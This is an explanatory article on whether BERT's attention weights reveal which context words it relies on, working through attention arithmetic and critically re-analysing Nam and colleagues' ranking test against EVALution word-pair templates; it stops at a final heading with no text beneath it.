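# Do BERT's attention weights show which context words it relies on? Tests against human-labelled relations

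## How BERT reads context and what an attention weight is

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. For each word in a text, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, that depends on the surrounding words, so "account" gets different vectors in sentences about a bank and about a witness. Information passes between words through attention, which assigns each pair of positions in the text a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight. These weights are easy to extract and draw as lines between words, with darker lines for larger weights, and many people have read such drawings as a record of which words mattered to the model. This interpretation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the weights agree with relations people recognise between words, such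 as an account being a kind of record. The second is that the weights show which words the model's output depends on.

BERT is an encoder, which means it turns existing text into vectors, while a chat model is a decoder, which writes new text. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) notes that encoders like BERT remain essential for search, filtering training data and scoring other models' outputs, largely because they process a lot of text efficiently. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), text encoders accounted for more than 45% of downloads from the top 50 publishers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, by October 2025, compared with 9.5% for text decoders, though downloads are only a rough sign of use.

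### Predicting hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. The main task was to predict hidden words. For example, "account" in the sentence "An account is a record of events" might be replaced with the token [MASK]. BERT then assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of "account". Here, the hidden word is the target word and all the others are context words. Nearly all the useful context in this sentence is to the right of the gap. BERT uses both sides at once, whereas a model that reads only from left to right would have just "An" to predict from.

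The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for BERT to predict. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" with "hairy" picked, the procedure replaces "hairy" with [MASK] 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. They mixed the three because [MASK] never appears in the later tasks that people adapt the model for. The mixture also means that BERT has to build a usable, context-dependent vector at every position, not just at [MASK], because nothing marks an ordinary-looking token as a replacement.

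BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, which include common words and fragments of words. A word outside the vocabulary is split into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a continuation. About 8% of words were split in the texts examined in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). To convert token weights to word weights, *What Does BERT Look At?* adds up the weights going to a word's pieces and averages the weights coming from them, which keeps the total that each word gives out at 1.

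The input also contains two tokens that don't stand for words. [CLS] comes first in every input, and its final vector is used as a summary of the whole input when classifying text. [SEP] marks the end of the input and also separates two texts that are entered together. Both were used in an additional training task, in which BERT predicted from the [CLS] vector whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source document or came from somewhere else. Because [CLS] and [SEP] occupy positions like any other token, they also receive attention weight, and [SEP] receives a lot of it.

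After this pre-training, users commonly add an output layer and train the model further on labelled examples of their own task. This fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, including those that produce attention weights. Off-the-shelf BERT is the model before these changes, so a result about its attention weights may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

### From query and key to attention weight

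BERT takes its architecture from the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention weights are computed by units called heads. A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three matrices learned in training, which produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The queries and keys are used only to calculate how much each position receives from each other position. The value vector is the content that a position passes on.

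To find how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head multiplies the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, number by number, and adds up the products. This dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head then divides it by the square root of $d_k$, the count of numbers in a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, the number of entries in each key. In the standard BERT model $d_k$ is 64, so the scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with scores this large, the next step would respond so little to small changes that training would hardly change the model. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

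That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions. The shares are the attention weights, and the head's output at position $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

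This example uses invented numbers to show the whole computation. The text is "robins are birds", without special tokens. Each key has four numbers, so the divisor is √4 = 2. Suppose the query at "robins" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Position | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robins | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| are | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
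| birds | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11. Dividing each one by that total gives weights of 0.24 for "robins", 0.09 for "are" and 0.67 for "birds", so "birds" contributes about two thirds of the mixture at "robins". If the value vectors, shortened here to two numbers, are (1, 0) for "robins", (0, 1) for "are" and (1, 1) for "birds", the head's output at "robins" is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.76).

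The attention weight from one word to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction. If the query at "birds" is (0, 2, 1, 1), its dot products with the same three keys are 0, 2 and 2, and the weights are 0.16 for "robins", 0.42 for "are" and 0.42 for "birds". The weight from "robins" to "birds" is therefore 0.67, while the weight from "birds" to "robins" is only 0.16. A study that reports "the attention between" two words omits the direction, which the reader needs. For a target word, the weight from the target to the context word is the more natural choice, because it controls how much the context word contributes to the target's vector.

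A weight is also a share of a fixed total, so it depends on the other words. If the text gains a fourth word whose key fits the query at "robins" even better, the weight on "birds" drops, although nothing about "birds" has changed. Each position's weights must sum to 1 in every head, even if the text contains nothing that the head responds to.

### Heads, layers and the residual connection

BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin and colleagues released and the one researchers usually study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. It represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and each head uses query, key and value vectors of 64 numbers. The heads in a layer process the same input in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can give most of its weight to the preceding token while another spreads its weight over the whole sentence. The layer then joins the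 12 outputs for each position end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix to combine them into a single vector.

Each ordered pair of tokens therefore has 144 attention weights, and a text of ten tokens has 14,400. Describing the attention from one word to another with a single number requires picking one head or averaging over several.

A residual connection adds the heads' combined output to the incoming vector, and the layer rescales the sum. Vaswani and colleagues write the result as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector and Sublayer(x) is what attention has computed from it. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with a residual connection of its own. Attention weights do not measure how much of each position's own vector these residual connections carry forward. In the example, the attention weight from "robins" to itself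 was 0.24, but its incoming vector is also added directly to the attention output, so 0.24 understates how much of "robins" is kept.

Attention weights become harder to interpret after the first layer. The first layer computes queries, keys and value vectors from the words as they entered the model, but each later layer computes them from the previous layer's output, which attention has already mixed. By layer 8, the vector at the position of "birds" may hold a good deal of information about "robins" and "are", so a weight of 0.67 on that position is a weight on the mixture. Information can also travel indirectly. It may move from "birds" to "are" in one layer and from "are" to "robins" in the next, with no direct weight between the two nouns.

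Clark and colleagues call an attention weight naturally interpretable because it is how much one word counts when a head computes the next vector for another. That is correct for a single head in a single layer, but BERT's output comes after twelve layers, and their own measurements give a reason for caution about using the weights to show what mattered to it. They ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage had two [SEP] tokens, which would together have received about 1/64 of the attention at a position if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues then computed how strongly the error in predicting masked words responds to a small change in each weight, and from layer 5 onwards the response for weights on [SEP] was very small. They guess that a head attends to [SEP] as a way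 of doing nothing when its particular function does not apply, since its attention must go somewhere. Changing a weight slightly is a weaker intervention than removing a token, but evidently such changes to the largest weights in the middle layers have little effect on the model's predictions.

### Reliance, and two ways for an explanation to be good

A model relies on a context word to the degree that its output would change if that word were removed or replaced. Suppose BERT gives "account" a probability of 0.40 in "An [MASK] is a record of events". If replacing "record" with an unrelated noun lowers that probability to 0.05, but replacing "events" with one lowers it only to 0.38, the prediction relies heavily on "record" and hardly on "events". Because this definition doesn't involve attention, researchers can test whether attention weights match reliance.

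Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a family of erasure tests based on the same idea. An experimenter deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and expects the model's decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and expects it to stay the same. These tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. It easily fails for language. If a text gives the same clue twice, deleting either mention may leave the prediction unchanged, so a word-by-word test would score both as unimportant even though the model needs one of them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, raise the same problem for components inside a model that perform the same function. Low reliance on one word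 therefore shows that the model can produce a similar output without that word in that text, but not that the model made no use of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep two qualities of an explanation strictly separate, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces people, which for context words means that it agrees with what they judge relevant. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, which for context words means that it reports the ones the output depends on. To show how far the two qualities can differ, they invent a system that colours the input words that supposedly drove a model's answer. It colours random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it do better at their task, since a sensible-looking picture accompanies a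 correct answer. The colouring is plausible for correct answers, but it isn't faithful, because it has no connection to anything the model computed.

An attention map can also look right to people without showing what the model relied on. In a map of "An [MASK] is a record of events", a thick line from [MASK] to "record" looks right to anyone who knows what an account is, but it would look just as right if BERT had got "account" entirely from "events". Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because labels reflect what people think a model should do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. A high score against word pairs that people have labelled is therefore evidence that attention is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the input or the model and observing the output. Researchers have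 disputed since 2019 whether attention passes tests of that kind. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that it is worth trying to judge any method as simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and so must fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. On that view, attention weights could be a fair guide to what BERT relies on for one relation between words and a poor guide for another.

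## How the ranking test is built from labelled word pairs

Checking attention against human judgement requires sentences in which people have already decided which context words bear on the target. Nam, Jurgens and colleagues (2022), in *An Attention-Based Model for Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications*, took such sentences from a data set of labelled word pairs. They ranked each sentence's context words by attention weight and recorded how high the words that should matter ranked. This measures only plausibility, because they did not remove words to see whether BERT's output changed.

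The ranking test was the second of four experiments in a project on teaching vocabulary. Nam and colleagues wanted to find sentences from which a reader can work out what an unfamiliar word means. For example, "Brewers will ferment corn kernels to make tesgüino" nearly defines "tesgüino", while a sentence saying that somebody's friends and family like tesgüino tells a reader very little. They trained a model built on BERT to predict how much a sentence reveals about a chosen word's meaning, then used the ranking test to see whether the model's attention went to the words that a reader would use as clues. Off-the-shelf BERT was only a baseline for that model, which probably explains why they describe its set-up in a few lines and leave some details open.

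### Word pairs that raters confirmed

The word pairs come from EVALution, a 2015 data set that Santus, Yung and colleagues describe in *EVALution 1.0*. They built it to train and test distributional semantic models, which represent each word as a vector computed from the words that occur near it in large collections of text. They took the pairs from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have linked English words by relations such as "is a kind of", and ConceptNet, a very large collection of everyday facts that its makers assembled automatically. Santus and colleagues didn't trust either resource as it stood. Lexicographers built WordNet without checking it against other people's judgements, and it lists "silly" as a kind of "child".

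Automatic filters removed terms with non-alphabetical characters, irrelevant relations, pairs that already appeared in reverse order and pairs already present in two earlier data sets. They also removed pairs whose words didn't occur in at least three relations. Many of the same words therefore appear in several relations, so a difference in scores between synonyms and parts, for example, is due less to vocabulary.

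About 13,000 pairs remained. Santus and colleagues then put each pair into a template sentence, such as "dog is a kind of animal", and had five people on a crowdsourcing site rate its truth from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They kept the pairs with at least three positive ratings, which were just under 60% of the total. In the templates below, X is the target word and Y is the pair word.

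| Relation | Template | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | X is a kind of Y | 1,880 |
| Antonym | X can be used as the opposite of Y | 1,600 |
| HasProperty | Y is to specify X | 1,297 |
| Synonym | X can be used with the same meaning of Y | 1,086 |
| PartOf | X is part of Y | 654 |
| HasA | X can have or can contain Y | 544 |
| MadeOf | X is made of Y | 317 |
| Entailment | If X is true, then also Y is true | 82 |
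| MemberOf | X is member of Y | 32 |

Santus and colleagues give the total as 7,429 pairs, but the rows add up to 7,492. The two numbers differ only in the order of their last two digits, so one is probably a misprint. Nam and colleagues reprint the table with 1,660 antonym pairs instead of 1,600, which fits neither total. These discrepancies are too small to affect the test. The uneven counts matter more, because IsA and Antonym together supply 46% of the sentences and weigh heavily in any average over all of them.

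Most of the five raters thought each sentence true, though as many as two may have disagreed. Santus and colleagues acknowledge that some relations depend on context. For example, "hot" and "warm" can pass for synonyms or antonyms. Nobody asked the raters which word in the sentence would help a reader most, so Nam and colleagues make that judgement themselves. In their example, "An account is a type of record" (a slight variation on the IsA template), the reader learns what an account is from the pair word "record", and how the two are related from the cue word "type". They argue that if attention is a sensible explanation of where the target's meaning comes from, both words should receive more weight than the rest. "Type" counts as a cue because of its place in the template, not because a rater labelled it as one.

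The step is reasonable for this sentence, since "an", "is", "a" and "of" give no information about accounts in particular. It is less justified for other relations. In the antonym template, a reader who noticed the pair word but missed "opposite" would get the wrong meaning, so a high rank for the pair word alone may not count as a success. The template "Y is to specify X" is also unnatural English. Nam and colleagues concede that the sentences are formulaic but accept this for the sake of control, because a fixed template leaves little doubt about where the clue is. But BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, where few sentences look like these, so its attention in ordinary prose may be different.

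### What BLESS has that EVALution lacks

BLESS is one of the data sets whose pairs Santus and colleagues filtered out. *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation* (Baroni and Lenci, 2011) introduced it for testing the same kind of model. It is narrower than EVALution, covering 200 concrete nouns, half living and half non-living, in 17 classes such as birds, tools and vehicles. Each noun is paired with words in five relations. For "alligator", these include "lizard" (another member of the same class), "animal" (a more general term), "mouth" (a part), "aquatic" (an attribute) and "swim" (an activity). Baroni and Lenci chose and checked the related words themselves, whereas EVALution relies on crowd ratings. Unlike EVALution, BLESS has no antonyms or synonyms. Baroni and Lenci left out synonyms partly because they doubted that anyone could find convincing ones for 200 concrete nouns.

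BLESS also pairs each noun with random, unrelated nouns, adjectives and verbs. EVALution has no such controls, and the ranking test needs them because the pair word is the last word of the sentence in seven of the nine templates. A head that gave most of its weight to the last word, regardless of meaning, would rank the pair word first in all seven relations. If "animal" ranked high in "An alligator is a kind of animal" but a random unrelated noun in the same place ranked low, the relation would be the likely reason, whereas if both ranked equally high, the likely reason would be position. Nam and colleagues compare attention with a random ordering of the words, which can't separate these two explanations.

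Word pairs can also differ in how closely the two words are associated, whatever relation their label names. Santus and colleagues measured this association with co-occurrence vectors, counting the two nearest content words on each side of every word. The vectors of paired words were slightly more alike for antonyms, synonyms, IsA, HasA, PartOf and MemberOf than for Entailment, HasProperty and MadeOf. If attention follows general association, the pair words in the first group should tend to rank higher, and that pattern would be weak evidence that BERT has detected the relation in the template.

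### Averaging the heads of off-the-shelf BERT

The test needs one number for each context word, so Nam and colleagues took the first, sixth and twelfth layers of off-the-shelf BERT and averaged the twelve heads in each:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{tj} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ from the target word at position $t$ to the context word at position $j$. Nam and colleagues describe the weights as those of context words "with respect to the target word", which most naturally means attention from the target to the context. They chose layers at several depths because different layers may represent different relations, and they ranked the words separately for each layer. The test does not use the 108 heads in the other nine layers.

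Averaging weights across heads can make it hard to see what a single head does. The table below uses invented weights from "account" in "An account is a type of record", with two heads instead of twelve. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weight from "account" to itself is zero in both heads.

| Context word | Head A | Head B | Average of A and B | Head B with 0.90 on [SEP] | Average with that version of B |
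|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.190 | 0.026 | 0.073 |
| is | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.040 | 0.095 |
| a | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.078 |
| type | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.103 |
| of | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| record | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.111 |

Head A ranks "record" first and "type" second, the order that scores best on the test. Head B ranks them last and second to last. The average of the two heads has the same order as Head B because Head A spreads its weight fairly evenly, with only 0.10 between its largest and smallest weights, while Head B's weights differ by as much as 0.39. Heads with sharp differences therefore dominate an average, whether or not they track meaning. A layer can score low even if one of its twelve heads ranks the pair word first in every sentence.

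Weight on [SEP] can reverse the outcome. Suppose Head B gives 0.90 of its weight to [SEP] and divides the remaining 0.10 among the words in the same proportions as before. It still ranks the words in the same order, but its weights are now so small that Head A determines the averaged ranking, and "record" moves from last place to first. Heads that put most of their weight on [SEP] therefore have almost no effect on how an average ranks the words. The problem could be serious in the sixth layer, one of the layers where Clark and colleagues found that most of the attention went to [SEP], although their passages were much longer than these template sentences.

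Nam and colleagues don't say how they treated [SEP]. Three defensible procedures would each give "record" a different rank with these weights. Leaving [SEP] out of the ranking after averaging would keep the order in the last column, with "record" first. Rescaling each head's weights so that the words alone sum to 1 before averaging would again put "record" last. Ranking the words within each head and averaging the ranks would put "record" in the middle, since Head A ranks it first and Head B ranks it last. This third result doesn't depend on [SEP].

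### The attention layer added on top of BERT

Nam and colleagues compared these averages with weights from an attention layer they added on top of BERT and trained for their own task. They replace the target word with [MASK] and run the text through BERT. The added layer computes a score for each context word from two of BERT's final vectors, the one at [MASK] and the one at the context word, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer then sets the weights to zero on the target and on padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length. The model multiplies each context vector by its weight and averages the results. Two more layers convert that average into a single number that predicts how informative the text is for the target word.

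Training adjusts the added layers and the last of BERT's twelve layers to bring this number closer to human ratings. Nam and colleagues trained one version of the model on 1,783 single sentences with 60 target words, for which crowdworkers had repeatedly picked the most and least informative of four sentences. They trained another on 67,833 longer passages with 933 target words, which an earlier research group had collected and had people rate on a four-point scale. Both sets of ratings apply to whole texts, and the model never receives a label for an individual word, so if its weights favour pair words, it wasn't directly taught to do so.

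The added layer gives each context word a single weight, which avoids the averaging problem. Setting the target's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights summing to less than 1 but doesn't change their order. A good score for this layer can't count as a good score for off-the-shelf BERT, because the layer is a new component with a different purpose, and it works on vectors from a partly retrained model that twelve layers have already mixed. Nam and colleagues suggest that combining the weights of several layers, as a method called attention rollout does, might give more accurate results.

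The comparison is also uncertain because Nam and colleagues hide the target behind [MASK] in the models they train, but don't make clear whether they also hid it for the off-the-shelf baseline. BERT can compute a query from the word "account" itself when it is visible, but has to build the query from the position and surrounding words when [MASK] replaces it, so the attention weights will generally differ.

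### From ranks to scores

The context word with the largest weight gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Nam and colleagues convert the rank of the pair word and the rank of the cue word into a normalised rank, where $N$ is the number of words in the sentence:

$$\text{normalised rank} = 1 - \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

The top-ranked word scores 1 and the bottom-ranked word scores 0, whatever the length of the sentence. "An account is a type of record" has six words to rank, excluding the target. With the weights in the last column of the table, "record" ranks first and scores 1, while "type" ranks second and scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With the plain average of the two heads, "type" ranks fifth and scores 0.2, and "record" ranks last and scores 0.

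The two words can't both come first, so the best result here is 1 for one of them and 0.8 for the other. Dropping one place lowers a word's normalised rank by 0.2 in this sentence but by only 0.125 in the synonym template, which has nine words besides the target. Ranks also discard the size of the weights. In the last column "record" leads "type" by less than 0.01, but a lead of 0.5 would produce the same ranking. This makes the measure easy to compare across sentences and layers, but a high normalised rank doesn't mean that a word receives a large share of the attention.

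The test also needs a rule for combining the weights of pair words that take up more than one token, including the 63 multiword expressions among EVALution's 1,829 terms. Adding the tokens' weights, as Clark and colleagues do, tends to favour longer words, while averaging them removes that advantage. Nam and colleagues don't say which rule they used.

### What a random ordering would score

Nam and colleagues take 0.5 as the chance level. If the order of the words is random, every rank from 1 to $N$ is equally likely for the pair word, and its average rank is $(N+1)/2$. Putting this into the formula gives

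$$1 - \frac{\frac{N+1}{2} - 1}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

for sentences of any length. The same holds for the cue word.

This derivation assumes that $N$ counts only the words that compete for a rank. "The number of words in a sentence" could also include the target, which would make $N$ equal to 7 for the account sentence. Suppose the target is counted but always comes last, as it would in the added layer, where its weight is zero. The pair word can then have any rank from 1 to $N-1$, with an average of $N/2$, and the chance level becomes

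$$1 - \frac{\frac{N}{2} - 1}{N-1} = \frac{N}{2(N-1)}$$

For $N = 7$, the score expected by chance is 7/12, or about 0.58. A score of 0.55 is therefore worse than chance, although it would look better than chance against a baseline of 0.5.

The published scores show that the target word did not always take last place in the ranking. If it had, no other word could score below $1/(N-1)$, which is 0.25 in the five-word template "X is made of Y". Yet one version of the added layer gives pair words in MadeOf sentences an average of 0.007, which would require sentences of more than 140 words. The first layer of off-the-shelf BERT gives pair words in IsA sentences an average of 0.034, also far below the minimum for a template that short. So 0.5 is very probably the right baseline for the added layer. For off-the-shelf BERT, it could still be too strict, because the model's heads can give weight to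 the target's own position. If the target was included in the ranking and usually came first, it would push every other word down a place, and the chance level in a seven-word sentence could be as low as 5/12, or 0.42.

The fewer sentences an average covers, the further it must be from 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. For a random order of $N$ words, the variance of the normalised rank is $(N+1)/(12(N-1))$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.34 for six words. The average random score over the 1,880 IsA pairs should then fall within about 0.015 of 0.5 in 95% of cases, but for the 32 MemberOf pairs the margin is about 0.12. Nam and colleagues' random orderings fit this prediction, with averages of 0.508 for IsA (95% interval 0.492 to 0.523) and 0.425 for MemberOf (0.307 to 0.543). A score of 0.6 would therefore be well beyond what a random order produces for IsA, but only weak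 evidence of a non-random order for MemberOf.

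## What the ranking test found, relation by relation

On average, of the three off-the-shelf BERT layers that Nam and colleagues tested, the sixth ranks pair words fairly high and cue words low, while the first and twelfth rank both in the lower half of the sentence's words. The attention layer that they trained on top of BERT ranks both slightly above the middle. When they put this layer on ELMo, an older language model that processes a sentence one word at a time in each direction, it ranks pair words much higher and cue words much lower than on BERT.

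| Source of the attention weights | Pair word | Cue word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.189 | 0.458 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.597 | 0.235 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.431 | 0.161 |
| Added layer on BERT, trained on passages | 0.542 | 0.585 |
| Added layer on ELMo | 0.808 | 0.328 |

These are average normalised ranks over all relations, where 1 means the word ranked first in its sentence and a random order would score 0.5. Nam and colleagues are right about cue words when they conclude that the off-the-shelf layers "consistently did not perform well" and that their added layer corrects this. On pair words, however, BERT's layer 6 scores higher than the layer they added to BERT, with no training for the task. The added layer's advantage is that it does passably on both words. Its two scores average 0.56 on BERT and 0.57 on ELMo. A ranking that always put the pair word first and the cue word second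 would average about 0.9.

### Scores far below one half

A model with no information about the words would score near 0.5, not near 0. Over roughly 7,500 sentences, a random order would average within about 0.008 of 0.5 in 95% of cases. Layer 12's score of 0.161 for cue words is more than forty times that far from 0.5, so something must be consistently placing these words near the bottom of the ranking.

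The clearest case is the pair word of IsA sentences in layer 1, which averages 0.034. In "An account is a type of record", one place in the ranking is worth 0.2, so an average of 0.034 means that the pair word came last in at least 80% of the sentences. A random order would put it last in about 17%. Reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.966, so these weights separate the pair word from the other words almost perfectly, but they rank it last instead of first. This may be because the heads in this layer favour words close to the target. The pair word is the furthest from the target in an IsA sentence, so such a preference would put it last regardless of meaning.

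Two scores in the table, layer 12's 0.431 for pair words and layer 1's 0.458 for cue words, may be slightly above chance rather than below it. If the target competes for a rank in the off-the-shelf layers and usually comes first, the score expected by chance falls from 0.5 to about 0.41 over the whole data set. The scores of 0.189, 0.235 and 0.161 would still be far below chance.

### Which relations pass

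Nam and colleagues count a word as captured when its average normalised rank in a relation beats the random baseline. The table below gives their results for the off-the-shelf layers and for pair words in the added layer on BERT. It also shows how many words each template has besides the target and whether the pair word comes last.

| Relation | Context words | Pair word last? | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Added layer, pair word |
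|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 9 | yes | cue | both | pair | above |
| Antonym | 8 | yes | cue | pair | pair | below |
| HasA | 6 | yes | neither | pair | pair | above |
| IsA | 5 | yes | neither | pair | neither | below |
| PartOf | 4 | yes | neither | neither | neither | above |
| MadeOf | 4 | yes | neither | neither | neither | above |
| MemberOf | 4 | yes | neither | neither | neither | above |
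| Entailment | 8 | no | neither | neither | neither | above |
| HasProperty | 4 | no | cue | neither | neither | above |

The entry for HasA in layer 12 differs from the published result. According to the published text, that layer captures both words, but the cue word's score there is 0.500 (95% interval 0.493 to 0.508), level with the baseline. With HasA excluded, the off-the-shelf layers capture both words only for Synonym, and only in layer 6.

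The added layer scores above 0.5 on the pair word in seven relations, on the cue word in six and on both in four. It therefore succeeds on at least one of the two words in all nine relations. The pair word fails in IsA and Antonym, where the cue word succeeds. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are awkward, because the pair word gives the most evidence of the target's meaning in those sentences. IsA and Antonym are also the two largest relations, and layer 6 captures the pair word in both. This helps to explain how layer 6 can capture the pair word in only four relations and still beat a layer that captures it in seven.

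Even where the added layer passes, it can miss an important clue. In a Synonym sentence with "record" as the pair word, it gives high weight to "record" and "with", but not to "same", which shows how the two terms are related. It does better on a sentence written for teaching, in which the barks and howls of dogs create too much din for sleep. With "din" hidden, the layer gives high weight to "howls", "dogs" and "too". In an uninformative sentence, it favours tokens such as "we" and the possessive "'s". Nam and colleagues chose these examples by hand and say that more analysis is needed to explain why the layer misses some clues.

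### Relation or template?

Each relation in the test has only one template. If pair words rank higher in Synonym sentences than in PartOf sentences, the reason could be the relation, the number of context words (nine in one template and four in the other), or the wording ("can be used with" in one and "is" in the other).

Layer 6 captures the pair word in every template where that word comes last and there are at least five context words, and in no others. It fails on the three shorter templates that end with the pair word and on the two that put it elsewhere. Layer 12 captures the pair word in the three templates that begin with "X can" and in no others. With only nine templates, a pattern like this could have arisen by chance, and nobody predicted it. But template shape is a simpler explanation than BERT detecting synonyms, antonyms and possession but not parts or members.

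The scoring method may explain some of the pattern. With the target in first place, the chance level is 0.375 in a five-word sentence and 0.444 in a ten-word sentence. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore harder to reach in the short templates, regardless of the relation.

General association between the words explains less. Layer 6 succeeds only among the six relations whose words Santus and colleagues found more closely associated, but it fails on two of these, PartOf and MemberOf. The added layer's results go against this explanation, since it captures the pair word in all three relations whose words are less associated and fails on two of the other six.

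To see how much position alone could achieve, consider a rule that ranks the context words from last to first and ignores what they are. It puts the pair word at the top in seven templates. In the Entailment template, "If X is true, then also Y is true", the pair word comes third of eight and scores 0.71, and in the HasProperty template it comes last and scores 0. Weighting by the number of pairs, the rule's overall score for pair words is

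$$\frac{6113 \times 1 + 82 \times 0.71 + 1297 \times 0}{7492} \approx 0.82$$

That is higher than any of the overall scores in the first table, including the 0.808 of the layer added to ELMo. The rule would also put both the pair word and the cue word above 0.5 in Antonym and Synonym sentences, where "opposite" and "same" are in the second half. A score of 0.808 is therefore not evidence that ELMo's layer found the related word, since a rule that takes no account of what the words are would score slightly higher. This doesn't prove that the layer follows such a rule.

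The lack of variation in some ranks is further evidence. The ELMo version's average scores for MemberOf sentences have 95% intervals of zero width. This can happen only if every value is the same, so all 32 sentences, such as "Star is member of constellation", must have produced the same rank whatever nouns they contained. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because a single sentence that differed by one place would have widened the interval to about 0.03.

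BERT shows a milder version of this. The interval for the cue word of HasA sentences in layer 12 is only 0.015 wide, although it covers 544 sentences with different pairs of words. That width implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a random order. The cue word therefore ranks within about one place of the middle in nearly all of these sentences, and changing the two content words has little effect on its rank.

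For the same reason, the number of sentences overstates the amount of evidence. A confidence interval over 1,880 IsA sentences is calculated as if they were separate observations, but they share every word except two. If the template largely fixes the order, the test has closer to nine observations than to 7,500. Suppose each template had an arbitrary order. In a four-word template, the chance that both the pair word and the cue word land in the top half is 2/4 × 1/3, or 1/6, and the longer templates have similar odds. On average, between one and two of the nine relations would then pass on both words by luck, and four or more would pass about one time in twenty. By this estimate, the added layer's four out of nine is a little better than luck. I would put little weight on that margin, because Nam and colleagues tested several versions of the layer and singled out this one.

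### The same layer after different training

The added layer's ranking also depends on which texts it was trained on. When trained on the single sentences, it gives the pair word in IsA sentences an average score of 0.024, which means it ranks the word last almost every time. A layer of the same design trained on the longer passages gives 0.230, or roughly one place above last. Both scores are well below chance. MadeOf varies even more: the version trained on passages scores its pair words above 0.5, and another version scores them 0.007. The labelled pairs and templates are the same in every case, so these scores describe a particular trained layer and can't be treated as a property of BERT.

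The way people wrote the single sentences may explain the 0.024. They were asked to place the target word towards the end where possible, and on average it comes 64% of the way through. Most of the clues in this training set therefore come before the target, whereas in an IsA template everything useful comes after it. A layer trained on these sentences could have learned that the words after the target rarely matter. Nam and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

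Training on single sentences also makes finding the clue less necessary, because the layer's task is to predict how informative a sentence is, and longer sentences tend to be more informative. Nam and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen text from the more informative group above one from the less informative group, so guessing gives 0.5. When they split the single sentences into a more and a less informative half, a baseline that used only sentence length scored 0.755, BERT without the added layer scored 0.743, and BERT with it scored 0.842. On the longer passages, length alone scored 0.507, barely better than guessing.

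The layer trained on single sentences scored 0.497 on the same kind of split of the passages, and what it had learned didn't carry over. The version trained on passages scored 0.752 on single sentences. So the version that places "record" last is very good at its own task on its own kind of sentence, and a layer can predict informativeness accurately even if its weights don't look sensible to a reader.

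### The case for fixed templates, and the missing controls

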